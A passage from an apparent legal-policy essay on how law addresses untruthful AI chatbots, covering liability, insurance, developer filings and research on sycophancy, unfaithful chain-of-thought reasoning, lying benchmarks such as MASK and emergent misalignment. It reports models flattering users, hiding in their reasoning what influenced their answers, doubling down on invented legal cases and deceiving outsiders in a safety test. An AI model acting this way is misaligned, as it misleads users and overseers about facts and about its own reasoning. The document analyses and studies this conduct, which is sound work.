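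If the user had been serious and had lost the money, a claim for negligent misrepresentation would probably still fail because the chatbot made no false statement of fact. "Genius" is an opinion, and a suggestion to invest is mostly opinion too. American law makes some exceptions for speakers who claim special knowledge or have set out to win the listener's confidence, so an app that presented itself as an expert investment adviser would be easier to sue than a general-purpose chatbot. The claim would also be stronger if the flattery included a checkable falsehood, such as an assurance that no other company sold the product. The user would still have to show that it was reasonable to trust the answer.

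People who have sued over flattery have alleged much worse injuries. According to Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025), Allan Brooks, an entrepreneur in Ontario, had used ChatGPT for emails and other work tasks for nearly two years when it changed without warning. He blames GPT-4o's flattery for a severe mental health crisis. The Superior Court of California coordinated his suit with others in February 2026. In *Doe v. OpenAI*, the *Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o fed a Silicon Valley entrepreneur's delusion that he had found a cure for sleep apnea, and told him that his work threatened a trillion-dollar industry. The plaintiff is the entrepreneur's former girlfriend, who says he harassed her. These claims, like Scott Winters's, treat flattery as a design defect, and nobody has yet won such a claim at trial.

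Most flattery causes no such injury. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted that all 2,000 were. In 51% of cases, on average, eleven AI models told the writers they were not at fault. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Compared with those who got a franker version, those who got a flattering one rated themselves about 25% more in the right, were 10% less willing to make amends, and rated the answers 9% higher in quality. The final version in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), covers three experiments with 2,405 participants and finds that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

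A court could do little about any of this. "You did what was right for you" is not a false statement of fact, and a user who enjoyed the answer does not want to complain. The friend who never got an apology probably has the best grievance, but the law does not compensate people for a missing apology.

Researchers have a similar difficulty with sycophancy, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) describes as hard to measure "when there is no right answer to violate". Its four studies also found that people liked one part of sycophancy, the model's excitement. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists the definitions in use, which range from agreeing with false claims to failing to question how a user describes a situation. Of these, only agreeing with a false claim gives a claimant a false statement to point to. Some tests give the model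 a made-up user profile and check whether its answers shift to match. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) warns that such tests may mistake ordinary personalisation for sycophancy, and a developer's lawyers would surely argue the same.

### A false account of the model's reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, in what is called a chain of thought. Researchers plant hints to test whether this text is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint evidently influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

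In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in all. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs. In those runs, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Earlier research had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers, so a user who reads only the answer will usually get an incomplete account of how the model reached it.

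These percentages depend on how cases are classified. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which reports experiments on small Llama and Gemma models, argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, a hint might prompt a model to look at option B again and find a good argument for it. That argument would then be a real part of how the model reached its answer, though not the full explanation. Other evidence is harder to reconcile with faithful reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes research on "Reasoning Theater", in which models settle on an answer early and keep producing reasoning for show.

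Suppose a chatbot recommends a pension plan and says that it chose the plan for its low fees, when the deciding factor was the user's remark that a friend liked the provider. If the plan suits the user, there is no loss. If it doesn't, the user will sue over the recommendation, and the false explanation will matter only if it persuaded the user to accept bad advice. Proving that the explanation was false would also be difficult. Young could put the same question to a model with and without the hint, but a claimant has a record of only one conversation and would need access to the same version of the model to rerun it.

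The law is stricter when a company must give reasons for a decision about someone, though this doesn't help people who only ask a chatbot for advice. American lenders who refuse credit have to state specific reasons, and the official commentary on that rule requires the reasons to describe the factors the lender actually considered. A bank that let a language model reject applicants and copied the model's explanations into its rejection letters could break the rule even if every rejection was justified. In the European Union, people can demand meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that this means the procedure and principles the company actually applied.

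### A confident guess that happens to be right

Suppose a customer asks a building merchant's chatbot whether a certain tile withstands frost. The chatbot has no information about the tile but says yes, and by luck it is right. The merchant was just as careless, and the chatbot's confidence just as unjustified, as if the tiles had cracked. But the customer's claim fails because the statement was true, and the customer has lost nothing.

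The law can still discourage guessing in the long run. If the chatbot guesses the answers to questions about 1,000 tiles and is right 90% of the time, about 100 answers are false, and customers whose terraces crack as a result can sue. The merchant can't tell in advance which guesses will be wrong, so the way to avoid claims is to have the chatbot check the catalogue or admit that it doesn't know. This works only when wrong guesses are expensive. A chatbot that guesses birthdays, an example Kalai and colleagues use, exposes nobody to a claim however often it is wrong.

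Advertising law goes further. Under a long-standing policy, the FTC expects a business to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim about its products before making it. A claim without one is deceptive even if it is true, because it implies evidence that the business does not have. The FTC relied on similar reasoning against DoNotPay over its "robot lawyer". If the FTC treated the merchant's chatbot as advertising, the lucky answer about frost could be unlawful. That would come close to a legal duty of calibration, though only for sellers' claims about their own products.

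### A one-sided selection of true facts

Half-truths are less safe for companies than one might expect. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), a case about statements to investors, the US Supreme Court distinguished half-truths from pure omissions with the example of a child who has eaten a whole cake. If he tells his parents he had dessert, that is a half-truth, and if he says nothing, that is a pure omission. The antifraud rule at issue covered only the half-truth. GPT-4o-mini's remark that a risky fund had "demonstrated strong returns" is also a half-truth. An investor who lost money by acting on it would have a respectable argument that it was misleading, but an investor whose chatbot never mentioned the better fund would not.

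People who get misleading political answers from a chatbot have usually bought nothing and lost no money. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, but only about 36% contained a factual error, so more than half failed without getting a fact wrong. Identifying bias takes more judgment than checking a date, and American courts would be wary of doing it for political speech, which the First Amendment protects strongly.

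Chatbots can also keep leaving out information after companies fix their errors. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) retested two chatbots in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. CyberScoop reports that their error rates had dropped to zero, but that ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of the candidates in primaries for governor 88.9% of the time. A candidate missing from the list has a grievance but no defamation claim, because the chatbot has said nothing about them.

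Court rules only partly restrict one-sided argument. American lawyers must tell the judge about a binding decision that directly contradicts their case if they know of it and the other side has not mentioned it. A lawyer whose chatbot found only helpful cases may not know of any such decision. The judge could still criticise the research, but it would be hard to call the lawyer dishonest.

### History and the dead

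In the United States and England, nobody can sue for defaming the dead, even when the accusation is serious and can be shown to be false. If a chatbot states that Marie Curie stole her discoveries from her husband, her descendants have a claim only if the answer also says something damaging about them. The accuracy rule in European data protection law covers only living people.

German law gives relatives somewhat more recourse. In 1971 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld a ban on Klaus Mann's novel *Mephisto*, whose main character was a thinly disguised and unflattering portrait of the dead actor Gustaf Gründgens. Gründgens's adopted son had obtained the ban. A family might use the same principle against a chatbot that seriously distorted a dead relative's life, though the protection weakens with time.

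A chatbot's false statement about an event, such as the wrong cause for a famine, usually has no victim in the legal sense. If a museum printed the error in its brochures and had to pulp them, it would lose money, but its claim would probably fail on reliance, since a museum can be expected to check its history. Germany punishes public denial of the Holocaust, but the offence requires intent, which a hallucination lacks.

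### Small errors, many users and the voting test

If a chatbot wrongly told five million people that they needed a professional photographer for a passport photo, and each of them wasted $10, they would lose $50 million in total. Each might be able to prove falsity, carelessness, reliance and loss, but it would not be sensible to sue over $10.

Class actions are meant to solve this problem by letting many people with small claims sue together. But an American judge normally has to find that the claimants' shared questions outweigh their individual ones. Here the chatbot may have worded its answer differently each time, and some users would have gone to a photographer anyway. Many companies' terms also require customers to take disputes individually to a private arbitrator. European consumer associations can sometimes avoid these obstacles by seeking a court order instead of damages, as Verbraucherzentrale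 NRW did against the beauty clinic.

Voting information is one area where errors spread thinly over many people have been measured. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search products. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The nonprofit judged that 5.9% could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. At that rate, if a million people had each asked one question about voting logistics, 59,000 would have received an answer that could have misled them in one of these ways.

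According to Gardner, about a third of Claude's answers about voting contained wrong or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on the web.

An earlier test in June found a similar rate of error and also counted omissions. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, asked six models 15 questions about voting in each of ten states. Of the 900 answers in English, 12% were outdated or inaccurate, and another 16% were essentially correct but unclear or missing something important, such as a deadline or a way to prove identity. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the date of the election as 4 November, a day late. Of the answers in Spanish, 18%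 were outdated or inaccurate. The researchers chose several of the states because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so these rates are probably higher than a national test would find.

A voter who believes Muse Spark and turns up on 4 November could show that the statement was false, and Meta would struggle to argue that it could not have checked the date of a national election. The company would point to its disclaimers and to the official website, but even a voter who overcame those arguments would lose, because negligent misrepresentation compensates financial loss and a lost vote is not a financial loss. Courts have sometimes awarded damages for a lost vote. In *Ashby v White*, an English case of 1703, a voter eventually won damages from an official who had refused his vote, even though his preferred candidates had won. But that official had a public duty to let him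 vote and had turned him away on purpose.

Other possible claimants do no better. A candidate who narrowly lost would have to prove how many supporters stayed at home because of a chatbot, and the false date was not a statement about the candidate. A charity that spent money correcting the error would probably lack standing in federal court, because the Supreme Court held in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) that an organisation cannot create an injury by choosing to spend money opposing the defendant's actions.

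A state government can sue without having lost anything. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI in June, shows that states are willing to sue chatbot companies. But state laws against deceiving people about when and how to vote generally apply only to those who know that the information is false or intend to mislead. When a model mixes up two dates, no person has that knowledge or intent. Consumer law also fits poorly, because a false voting date is not material to the purchase of a product. A state would have a better case if the company had advertised its chatbot as a reliable guide to voting.

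### What the model believed

Almost no claimant has to prove that a chatbot lied, which is what the clearest research on lying measures. The MASK benchmark of Ren and colleagues contains 1,500 scenarios designed to elicit lies. Among the early-2025 models for which they list results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6% of cases, and Grok 2 most often, in 63.0%. No model was openly honest in more than 46% of cases, because models often avoided the question instead of lying.

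*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of scenario in the benchmark, which it uses to test a way of making models more honest. One is a request for invented statistics. Another, "doubling down", tests whether a model will stand by a falsehood it has already told. ChatGPT did something that looks very similar when it assured Steven Schwartz that *Varghese* was a real case. Nobody in *Mata* investigated whether the model internally represented the case as fake, and Judge Castel had no reason to, because the sanction would have been the same either way.

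MASK, a test of lying, leaves out lies by omission and questions on which the truth is subjective or widely disputed. Like courts, Ren and colleagues wanted falsehoods they could verify, so their test provides little evidence about the forms of dishonesty that are hardest to reach through the law.

Lawyers may eventually have better evidence of what a model believed. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) trains two probes, simple programs that read a model's internal activity. One predicts the correct answer to a question, and the other predicts the answer the model will choose. If they disagree, the model may have had the right information and given a different answer. In a negligence case, such a disagreement could help show that the developer had a way to catch the error. But it would not create a claim where the statement was true or nobody had lost anything.

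When a claim depends on belief, as in cases that require actual malice, courts consider what a person believed. A financial adviser who calls a plan excellent while thinking it hopeless may have committed fraud, because an insincere opinion misstates the adviser's own view. A flattering chatbot could do much the same thing without any employee giving an insincere opinion. Even outright deception may lead to no claim if it harms no one. In July 2026, a model deceived outsiders during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which reported no resulting harm.

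A private claim is strongest when there is an identifiable victim, a fact the court can check and a loss it can measure in money. Jake Moffatt's claim had all three. Praise for a bad plan usually contains no fact to check, a chatbot's false account of its own reasoning causes no measurable loss, and an error about a famine has no identifiable victim. The voter who arrives a day late can point to a checkable fact but not to a measurable loss. Sanctions and regulatory action don't require a loss, but they also work best against statements that are easy to check, such as a citation or a medical licence number.

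These limits are reasonable because few people would want judges to decide whether a compliment was deserved or a summary of a famine was balanced, and a company could hardly operate if every wrong date led to a lawsuit. But the limits depend on a statement's consequences and how easily it can be proved false, so they give developers much less reason to care whether their models are honest.

In the table below, "covered" means the law can apply to the kind of untruthfulness listed if the claimant or authority proves the rest of its case. "Partly covered" means the law can apply only for some subjects, speakers or countries, or that courts have not settled whether it applies.

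| Kind of untruthfulness | Negligent misrepresentation | Defamation and reputation law | Court sanctions | Injury claims | Regulators' rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False fact that costs a customer money | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Invented crime by a living person | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Partly covered |
| Invented case in a court filing | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
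| False advice that causes physical harm | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Partly covered | Partly covered |
| False claim to be human or to hold a licence | Partly covered | Not covered | Not covered | Partly covered | Covered |
| One-sided selection of true facts | Partly covered | Partly covered | Partly covered | Partly covered | Partly covered |
| Flattery | Partly covered | Not covered | Not covered | Partly covered | Partly covered |
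| False account of the model's reasoning | Partly covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Partly covered |
| Confident guess that is right | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Partly covered |
| Small financial loss to each of many users | Partly covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Partly covered |
| Wrong information about voting | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Partly covered |
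| False statement about a dead person | Not covered | Partly covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| False statement about a historical event | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

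## How the cost of liability changes what models say

A model's developer may pay nothing even when a chatbot's false answer breaks the law. Its contracts may pass the loss to a customer, an insurer may cover it, or the claimant may have sued someone else. A developer that does expect to pay can improve the model or look for a cheaper way to reduce its liability.

### Contracts

Under developers' terms, the people who use a model are mostly responsible for checking its answers. Anthropic requires schools that buy access to Claude to judge whether its answers suit their purpose, and to tell their users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. It also warns consumers in its terms that answers can be wrong "even if they appear accurate because of their level of detail or specificity", according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

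Anthropic also forbids consumers to rely on Claude when they buy or sell securities, but since September 2026 it has sold a version for financial advisers. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the company stresses that a human must review and approve any investment recommendation. An adviser who passes on a false answer would be in much the same position as a lawyer who cites an invented case in a filing.

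Some contracts also cap what a user can recover. OpenAI's terms have limited its liability to the greater of $100 or the fees the user paid over the previous twelve months. Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240. Courts don't always enforce such caps, and California law voids contract terms that exempt a company from responsibility for its own fraud. A cap cannot bind people who never agreed to it, so defamation claimants such as Mark Walters and Wolf River Electric threaten a developer more than most of its customers do.

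The deployer has less protection. Air Canada and the German beauty clinic were both held responsible for their chatbots, and a deployer can recover from its supplier only what their contract allows. Developers offer indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's legal losses, but mainly for intellectual property claims. Anthropic, for example, promises in its commercial terms to defend paying customers if someone claims that Claude's output infringes a copyright or patent, but makes no similar promise about false output.

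The money at stake probably explains the difference. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Customers worry about copyright claims and have bargained for protection against them, while claims over false answers have so far been too rare and too small to make customers demand the same protection.

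A few courts may shift more of the cost back to suppliers. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* treats it as settled that AI agents are tools whose actions the law attributes to the people or companies behind them. It also discusses a 2024 ruling that let a job applicant sue Workday, whose software screens applications for employers. The court accepted that Workday might be liable as the employers' agent. That case concerned discrimination, but a customer misled by a chatbot could try the same argument against the chatbot's developer.

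### Insurance

American businesses usually carry commercial general liability insurance, which covers bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. Many also buy errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers financial losses caused by professional mistakes. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' wording still doesn't mention AI, so a company may discover only after a claim whether it is covered.

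The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury, damage and libel. A narrower one removes only the category that includes libel, so a business whose chatbot falsely accused someone of a crime would have to pay for its own defence. By September, thousands of general liability policies had such an exclusion, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) found exclusions spreading to errors-and-omissions policies too, and warned insurance brokers that most of their clients had not checked their policies.

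The exclusions may be hard to apply. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over coverage and notes that businesses already use AI to draft marketing material and screen job applicants. If an employee rewrites an AI draft and adds a libel, an insurer and its customer could reasonably disagree about whether the libel arose out of AI. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, said a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

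The insurance exclusions could make chatbots more truthful. An insured company has little reason to spend money on its chatbot's accuracy if its premium doesn't depend on it, and an exclusion makes the company bear its own losses again. Because a small firm cannot lose more than it owns, it might instead ignore the risk or stop using a chatbot.

Insurance can also encourage accuracy if the insurer measures it. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover for AI errors, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. The *Financial Times* reported that it pays out if a system performs worse than it did when Armilla first assessed it, for example if its accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The customer therefore has to know its system's error rate, which many companies don't. But the policy mainly rewards keeping that rate steady, and a company would need the prospect of a lower premium to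 reduce its errors.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first describe what might go wrong. Anthropic did so in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing. The risks include the spread of dangerous misinformation, cyberattacks and the loss of key staff.

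According to Almazora, Anthropic expects that people may sue it for product liability, negligence, consumer protection violations and failure to warn. These claims could concern its models' outputs, its AI agents' actions or how customers use them. The company adds that courts have not settled whether AI systems are products or services. It also disclosed that the FTC had sent it a formal demand for information that month, on subjects including consumer protection and product safety.

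Lawyers write risk factors partly to protect a company from shareholders who might later complain that it hid a danger, so listing a risk doesn't show that the company has changed anything because of it. The details are more informative. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, citing a Reuters report on a draft of the prospectus, says Anthropic doubts that its contractual caps would be "enforceable or adequate" for claims over autonomous agents. An agent with access to a customer's systems can delete data or move money, and one such mistake could cost more than thousands of wrong fares. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

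If the company bases its spending on these worries, liability will do more to make its agents act safely than to make its chatbot's answers true. An agent that misreports what it has done is both unsafe and untruthful, but an agent can also wipe a database and describe its work accurately.

### When answering pays

A simple model shows how an expected loss should affect a chatbot's answers. Suppose a right answer is worth *B* to the company, and declining to answer is worth nothing. A wrong answer leads to a legal loss of *L* with probability *q*, so on average it costs *qL*. If the chance that the answer is right is *p*, the expected value of answering is

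*pB* − (1 − *p*)*qL*.

This is positive only if

*p* > *qL* / (*B* + *qL*).

The company should want its chatbot to answer only when its chance of being right is above the threshold on the right-hand side. In the table, *B* is one cent.

| Type of answer | *L* | *q* | *qL* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule about an air fare | $650.88 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.65 cents | 0.39 |
| Accusation against a named person | $1 million | 1 in a million | 100 cents | 0.99 |
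| Flattery | $0 | Any | 0 cents | 0 |

The $650.88 is Jake Moffatt's actual damages in Canadian dollars, but the $1 million and the values of *B* and *q* are illustrative. Different values would move the thresholds but would be less likely to change their order. A company with these costs would let its chatbot guess about fares even when the guess was probably wrong, require near certainty before it accused anyone of a crime, and let it flatter people freely.

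Kalai and colleagues propose an exam scoring rule that leads to the same kind of threshold. They would tell a model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, or nine when *t* is 0.9. In the liability model, the equivalent penalty is *qL*/*B*, which is about 0.65 for the fare, 100 for the accusation and zero for flattery. Most tests of models also set the penalty at zero.

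The penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose has a practical advantage over a legal one because it applies immediately to every wrong answer on the test. Lawsuits follow very few wrong answers and may take years. The developer has to translate the threat of a lawsuit into training, and the model must then estimate its own *p* well enough to use the threshold. The tests by Sadi and colleagues suggest that many models still express that estimate poorly.

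In the model, the cheaper responses to liability, disclaimers and insurance, both lower the threshold. If a disclaimer halves the chance that a wrong fare leads to a payout, the threshold falls from 0.39 to about 0.25, and the company can let its chatbot guess more often. If an insured company pays only the first $50,000 of a $1 million libel claim, its expected cost per wrong accusation falls from 100 cents to 5, which lowers its threshold from 0.99 to 0.83. If its policy excluded AI claims, the threshold would return to 0.99.

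True statements can also cost a company money, because people sometimes sue over them and the company has to pay lawyers even when it wins. Suppose one true accusation in a million leads to a lawsuit that costs $50,000 to defend. That averages 5 cents per accusation, five times what the answer is worth. The cheapest policy would then be to keep the chatbot from discussing the accused person at all, even if the company were certain of the facts.

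### What companies have done

OpenAI appears to have blocked ChatGPT from naming a few people. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it was about to write certain names. Among them were Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over an invented conviction; Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to a sexual harassment scandal; and Guido Scorza, a member of the Italian data protection authority who had asked OpenAI to remove his data. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged another name, David Mayer, by mistake, but it did not explain the others.

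The block was a filter on ChatGPT, and *Ars Technica* found that it did not affect developers who connected to the same models directly. The filter also kept ChatGPT from naming anyone else called Brian Hood, even though they had not complained. A researcher showed that the name David Mayer, hidden in faint letters in an image, could stop a conversation.

On 30 October 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google about Gemma, a family of models that anyone can download. When asked whether Blackburn had been accused of rape, Gemma had invented an accusation involving a state trooper and placed it in a 1987 election campaign, eleven years before she first ran for the state senate. Blackburn called this defamation and mentioned Robby Starbuck's lawsuit, which was then a week old. Within days Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, and said it had never intended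 Gemma to answer consumers' factual questions. Developers could still use the model in their own software, so the removal made the false story harder to find without making Gemma less likely to invent it.

Some companies correct the answer someone complained about, as Google eventually did for the Munich publishers. If James Keene's account is accurate, such corrections don't always last. In January 2026, after an investigation by *The Guardian*, Google removed AI Overviews about the normal range for liver blood tests, but the newspaper found that slightly different searches still produced them.

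Other companies have their chatbots avoid whole subjects. In 2024 Google had its Gemini chatbot refuse questions about elections and refer people to its search engine. Under Evans and colleagues' definition of truthfulness, a chatbot that never answers is perfectly truthful, so a fair test of progress must also count correct answers.

Training can do better than this. Alongside the paper by Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

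| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

Per hundred questions, the newer model gave two fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones. If a right answer is worth one cent and a wrong one costs *c* cents, the older model earns 24 − 75*c* cents per hundred questions and the newer one earns 22 − 26*c*. The newer model is worth more when *c* exceeds about 0.04. At the fare question's penalty of 0.65, it earns about 5 cents per hundred questions, while the older model loses about 25. Both models date from 2025 and the test was chosen for its difficulty, but the comparison shows that an improvement in the model itself can prevent many falsehoods while losing few useful answers.

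Connecting a model to reliable documents can reduce errors without so many refusals. Air Canada's chatbot would have given the right answer if it had drawn on the page it linked to. But a model can still misstate the documents it retrieves, as happened with the legal research tools and the Munich overviews.

### Whether liability caused the improvements

The table sets each response against the evidence that the law brought it about.

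| Response | Effect on what the model tells users | Evidence that the law prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer disclaimers | None | Strong: DeepSeek promised them to end an Italian investigation |
| Blocked names and words | Removes true and false statements | Strong: several blocked people had complained, and the German clinic blocked "specialist" after a legal warning |
| Correction for one complainant | Removes one falsehood, sometimes temporarily | Strong: the Munich overviews changed after the publishers' complaints |
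| Withdrawn product | None where the model remains available | Moderate: a senator alleged defamation, but had not sued |
| Refusal of a whole subject | Removes true and false statements | Weak: Google described its election rule as a precaution |
| Better training and search | Fewer false statements, with most true ones kept | Weak: customers want this anyway |

The evidence that liability changes developers' behavior is strongest for the changes that do least for truthfulness, partly because outsiders can see their cause more easily. When a developer adds a filter soon after receiving a lawyer's letter, the reason is obvious, but developers rarely explain which reasons led them to train a better model. If *Starbuck* or another case reaches discovery, emails about the threat of lawsuits could show whether liability was one of them.

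Still, ordinary demand probably explains most of the accuracy work. In March 2023, OpenAI advertised its new GPT-4 model as 40% more likely than its predecessor to give factual answers in the company's own tests. This was before Hood's lawyers wrote to the company and before Walters sued in June. Publicity can also improve accuracy without any legal threat. The two chatbots that States United Democracy Center retested had stopped making errors about voting, although almost no voter could have sued over the original mistakes.

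If wrong answers also drive customers away, the law may add little to a company's reasons for caution. Suppose each wrong answer costs *W* in lost business, whether or not anyone sues. The threshold in the model becomes (*W* + *qL*)/(*B* + *W* + *qL*). If *B* and *W* are both one cent, a company with no legal exposure should want its chatbot to be at least 50% sure before answering a question about fares, and the risk of a claim like Moffatt's raises this only to 62%. For an accusation against a named person, the legal risk raises the threshold from 50% to 99%. Liability should therefore matter most for statements that rarely bother the customer who reads them but badly hurt someone else.

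Defamation law in the United States and England does not protect the dead, which suggests a way to test whether fear of defamation suits has made models more careful. If it has, models should invent fewer crimes about living people than about equally well-known people who died recently, and the gap should have grown since 2023. Ordinary accuracy work should reduce errors about both groups about equally. Researchers could test old and new versions of the same models, though they would have to do so both with and without the filters added to them. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

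Liability is also hard to separate from demand because it can create demand. A vendor that improves its legal research tool is responding to demand from lawyers, but court sanctions have made that demand stronger. Likewise, if insurers refuse to cover chatbot errors and courts keep holding businesses responsible for them, companies that deploy chatbots, such as Air Canada, will have reason to ask developers for evidence of accuracy before they buy. This indirect route is probably the most promising way for liability to affect the models themselves, because a large customer can reject an inaccurate model, while a person it has defamed can only ask for a correction.

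The incentive is reversed for flattery. People in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues rated flattering answers higher, which makes *W* negative in the model. The company gains from the untruthful answer and faces no legal cost to offset the gain.

### Whether the gains carry over

A company that makes its model more truthful where the law penalises falsehoods might also make it more honest elsewhere. Disclaimers and filters that block certain names, the measures most clearly due to legal pressure, cannot have this wider benefit because they don't change the model.

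When the company does retrain its model, the result depends on what it trains the model on. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models at Anthropic. Training a model directly on situations resembling a test of misbehaviour improved its score on that test, but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the test used fictional scenarios in which the model itself faced the temptation. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, and on stories in which AI systems behave well, also helped.

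Legal pressure seems more likely to produce training against specific falsehoods than broader training in honesty. A developer worried about sanctions and libel has a short list of outputs to eliminate, such as invented court decisions and criminal convictions. It can collect examples, penalise them in training and test the model on similar cases. If the findings of Kutasov and colleagues apply, the model will stop inventing convictions but may flatter its users as much as before. Plaintiffs and regulators rarely ask for the broader training, which gives a model reasons to be honest that could also apply to cases nobody has complained about.

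Even training intended to be broad often has narrow effects. Lindsey, who leads Anthropic's interpretability team, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the opposite conclusion, which makes this claim more credible. The claim is consistent with the earlier study, which showed only that some training carries over.

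Models that researchers deliberately made worse provide more hopeful evidence. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI models to give incorrect advice in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. The models then behaved badly in unrelated conversations too, but a few hundred examples of good behaviour undid most of the damage. Tolerating false medical advice in training data might therefore make a model less honest in general, and liability for such advice gives developers a reason to remove it. However, the researchers were repairing models they had damaged, so the experiments don't show that an ordinary model would become less sycophantic if it learned to cite only real cases.

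The effect on honesty also depends on which kind of accuracy a developer pursues. In the MASK results, models with more factual knowledge were no more honest, so teaching a model more facts probably does little for honesty. Teaching it to admit uncertainty is closer to teaching honesty, because the model has to report how certain it is instead of giving whatever answer scores best. A model that has learned to do this for court citations might also do it for birthdays. It is less clear why this training would make the model more likely to tell a user that a business plan is bad, since it may have no doubt about the plan and be avoiding an unwelcome answer.

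## Proposals for a general duty of truthfulness

When the law misses dishonesty, it is usually because nobody can show a loss, a victim or an effect on a purchase. Some researchers would drop those requirements and penalise untruthfulness itself. Neither the United States nor the European Union has a general duty of truthfulness, but scholars have developed two detailed versions of one, and the American government has begun to write its own truth standards.

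### Negligent falsehoods

Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. Their example is a system that sells hats and claims that they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one kind. Evaluators with all the known facts about the hats first decide how likely the claim is to be false. They then compare it with what other sales systems would say about the same hats. If nearly all of those systems would give a more accurate answer or admit that they don't know, the claim was negligent, whether or not anyone bought a hat.

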